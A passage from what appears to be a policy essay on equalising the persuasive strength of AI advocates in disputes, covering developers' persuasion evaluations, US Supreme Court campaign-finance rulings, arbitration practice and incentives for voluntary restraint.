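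Developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion differently. In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it evaluates. In April of that year, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework and left it to its usage rules and other policies. Neither company promised to keep its model's persuasive ability close to a rival's. Tests built for these frameworks could still supply some methods for a parity test, but the weak agreement between persuasion tests suggests that their scores are a poor substitute for debate ratings.

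### Whether the law allows equalising

In the United States, a law that handicapped the stronger speaker could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. The Supreme Court has twice struck down laws that tried to even out election campaigns, each time by five votes to four.

*Davis v. Federal Election Commission* (2008) concerned a law on candidates for Congress who paid for their own campaigns. If a candidate spent more than $350,000 of their own money, the opponent could accept donations of up to three times the usual limit. The Court held that the law penalised the wealthy candidate for speaking, and that the government had no legitimate interest in making candidates' chances more equal.

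*Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011) went further. Arizona gave publicly funded candidates an initial grant. If a privately funded opponent and the groups supporting that opponent spent more than the grant, the state gave the publicly funded candidate roughly another dollar for each extra dollar they spent, up to a cap. The dissenting justices pointed out that the law restricted nobody's speech and added to the total. The majority still held that it burdened the privately funded candidate, whose speech would trigger payments to a rival.

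In the Arizona case, the Court struck down help for the weaker side, which looks like the mildest way to close a gap. The Court objected to tying the help to the opponent's spending, not to public funding as such, so a fixed grant is safer. By analogy, a government body's rule would be less likely to be struck down if it gave both sides the same model at the start than if it gave the weaker side more computing each time the stronger side bought some.

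These cases apply only partly to commercial advocates. The constitutional protection restrains only the government, so a private marketplace or arbitration body can write whatever limits it likes into its contracts. The cases are also about political campaigns, which the Court protects more strongly than advertising. And courts already restrict speech in their own proceedings by limiting the length of written arguments and the time for oral ones, but those limits normally apply equally to both sides. It would be unusual for a public tribunal to give one company half as many words as its opponent because its advocate was better, and that company could plausibly complain that the hearing was unfair. A law that handicapped AI advocates in public debate over legislation would be the most likely to be struck down.

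### The case for voluntary compliance

Legal compulsion is uncertain, but there are good reasons to think some companies would comply by choice. In the invented example, both companies prefer 50 each to 40 each, so a forum that could guarantee restraint would be worth up to 10 to each of them in every dispute, and it could charge for the service. Some employers and unions already make similar bargains. Ashenfelter and colleagues describe contracts that send certain grievances to "expedited arbitration", which usually bars lawyers and produces decisions that set no precedent. The lack of precedent probably helps the ban on lawyers hold, because each side has less to gain from winning a decision that doesn't affect later cases.

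The prospect of further disputes can also lead companies to hold back. Suppose two companies may face each other again after each dispute, and each will permanently switch to full strength once it catches the other using it. If they always notice, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance of another dispute is above about 62%. If they notice only a quarter of the time, the chance has to be above about 86%. Better detection therefore makes voluntary restraint possible between companies that are less likely to meet again.

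The New Jersey record is discouraging. The same towns and unions met repeatedly and could see each other's lawyers, yet they increasingly hired them anyway. Employers used a lawyer in 57% of disputes when their bargaining unit had never been to arbitration, and in 68% when it had been at least four times. Laboratory experiments are more encouraging because cooperation in them tends to rise with experience and when people understand the dilemma. But cooperation falls as the gain from cheating grows, and that gain may be very big in a large commercial dispute.

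All of this assumes both companies could escalate. If only one of them has access to the stronger advocate, it gets 66 without an agreement and 50 with one, so it has no reason to sign. It might still sign before any dispute arises, when it doesn't know whether its rival will have caught up by the time one does. Otherwise the pressure to sign has to come from customers who refuse to deal with it unless disputes are heard in a fair forum.

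Customers can apply that pressure only if they know they are at a disadvantage, and the people with weaker agents in Project Deal mostly didn't know. A forum could tell them by publishing how often each company's advocate wins, against what kind of opponent, and how often later evidence overturned the verdict. A company that wins nine in ten disputes against customers with weaker advocates could still claim that it is usually in the right, but the claim would be harder to believe if the company refused to let those customers use an equal advocate.
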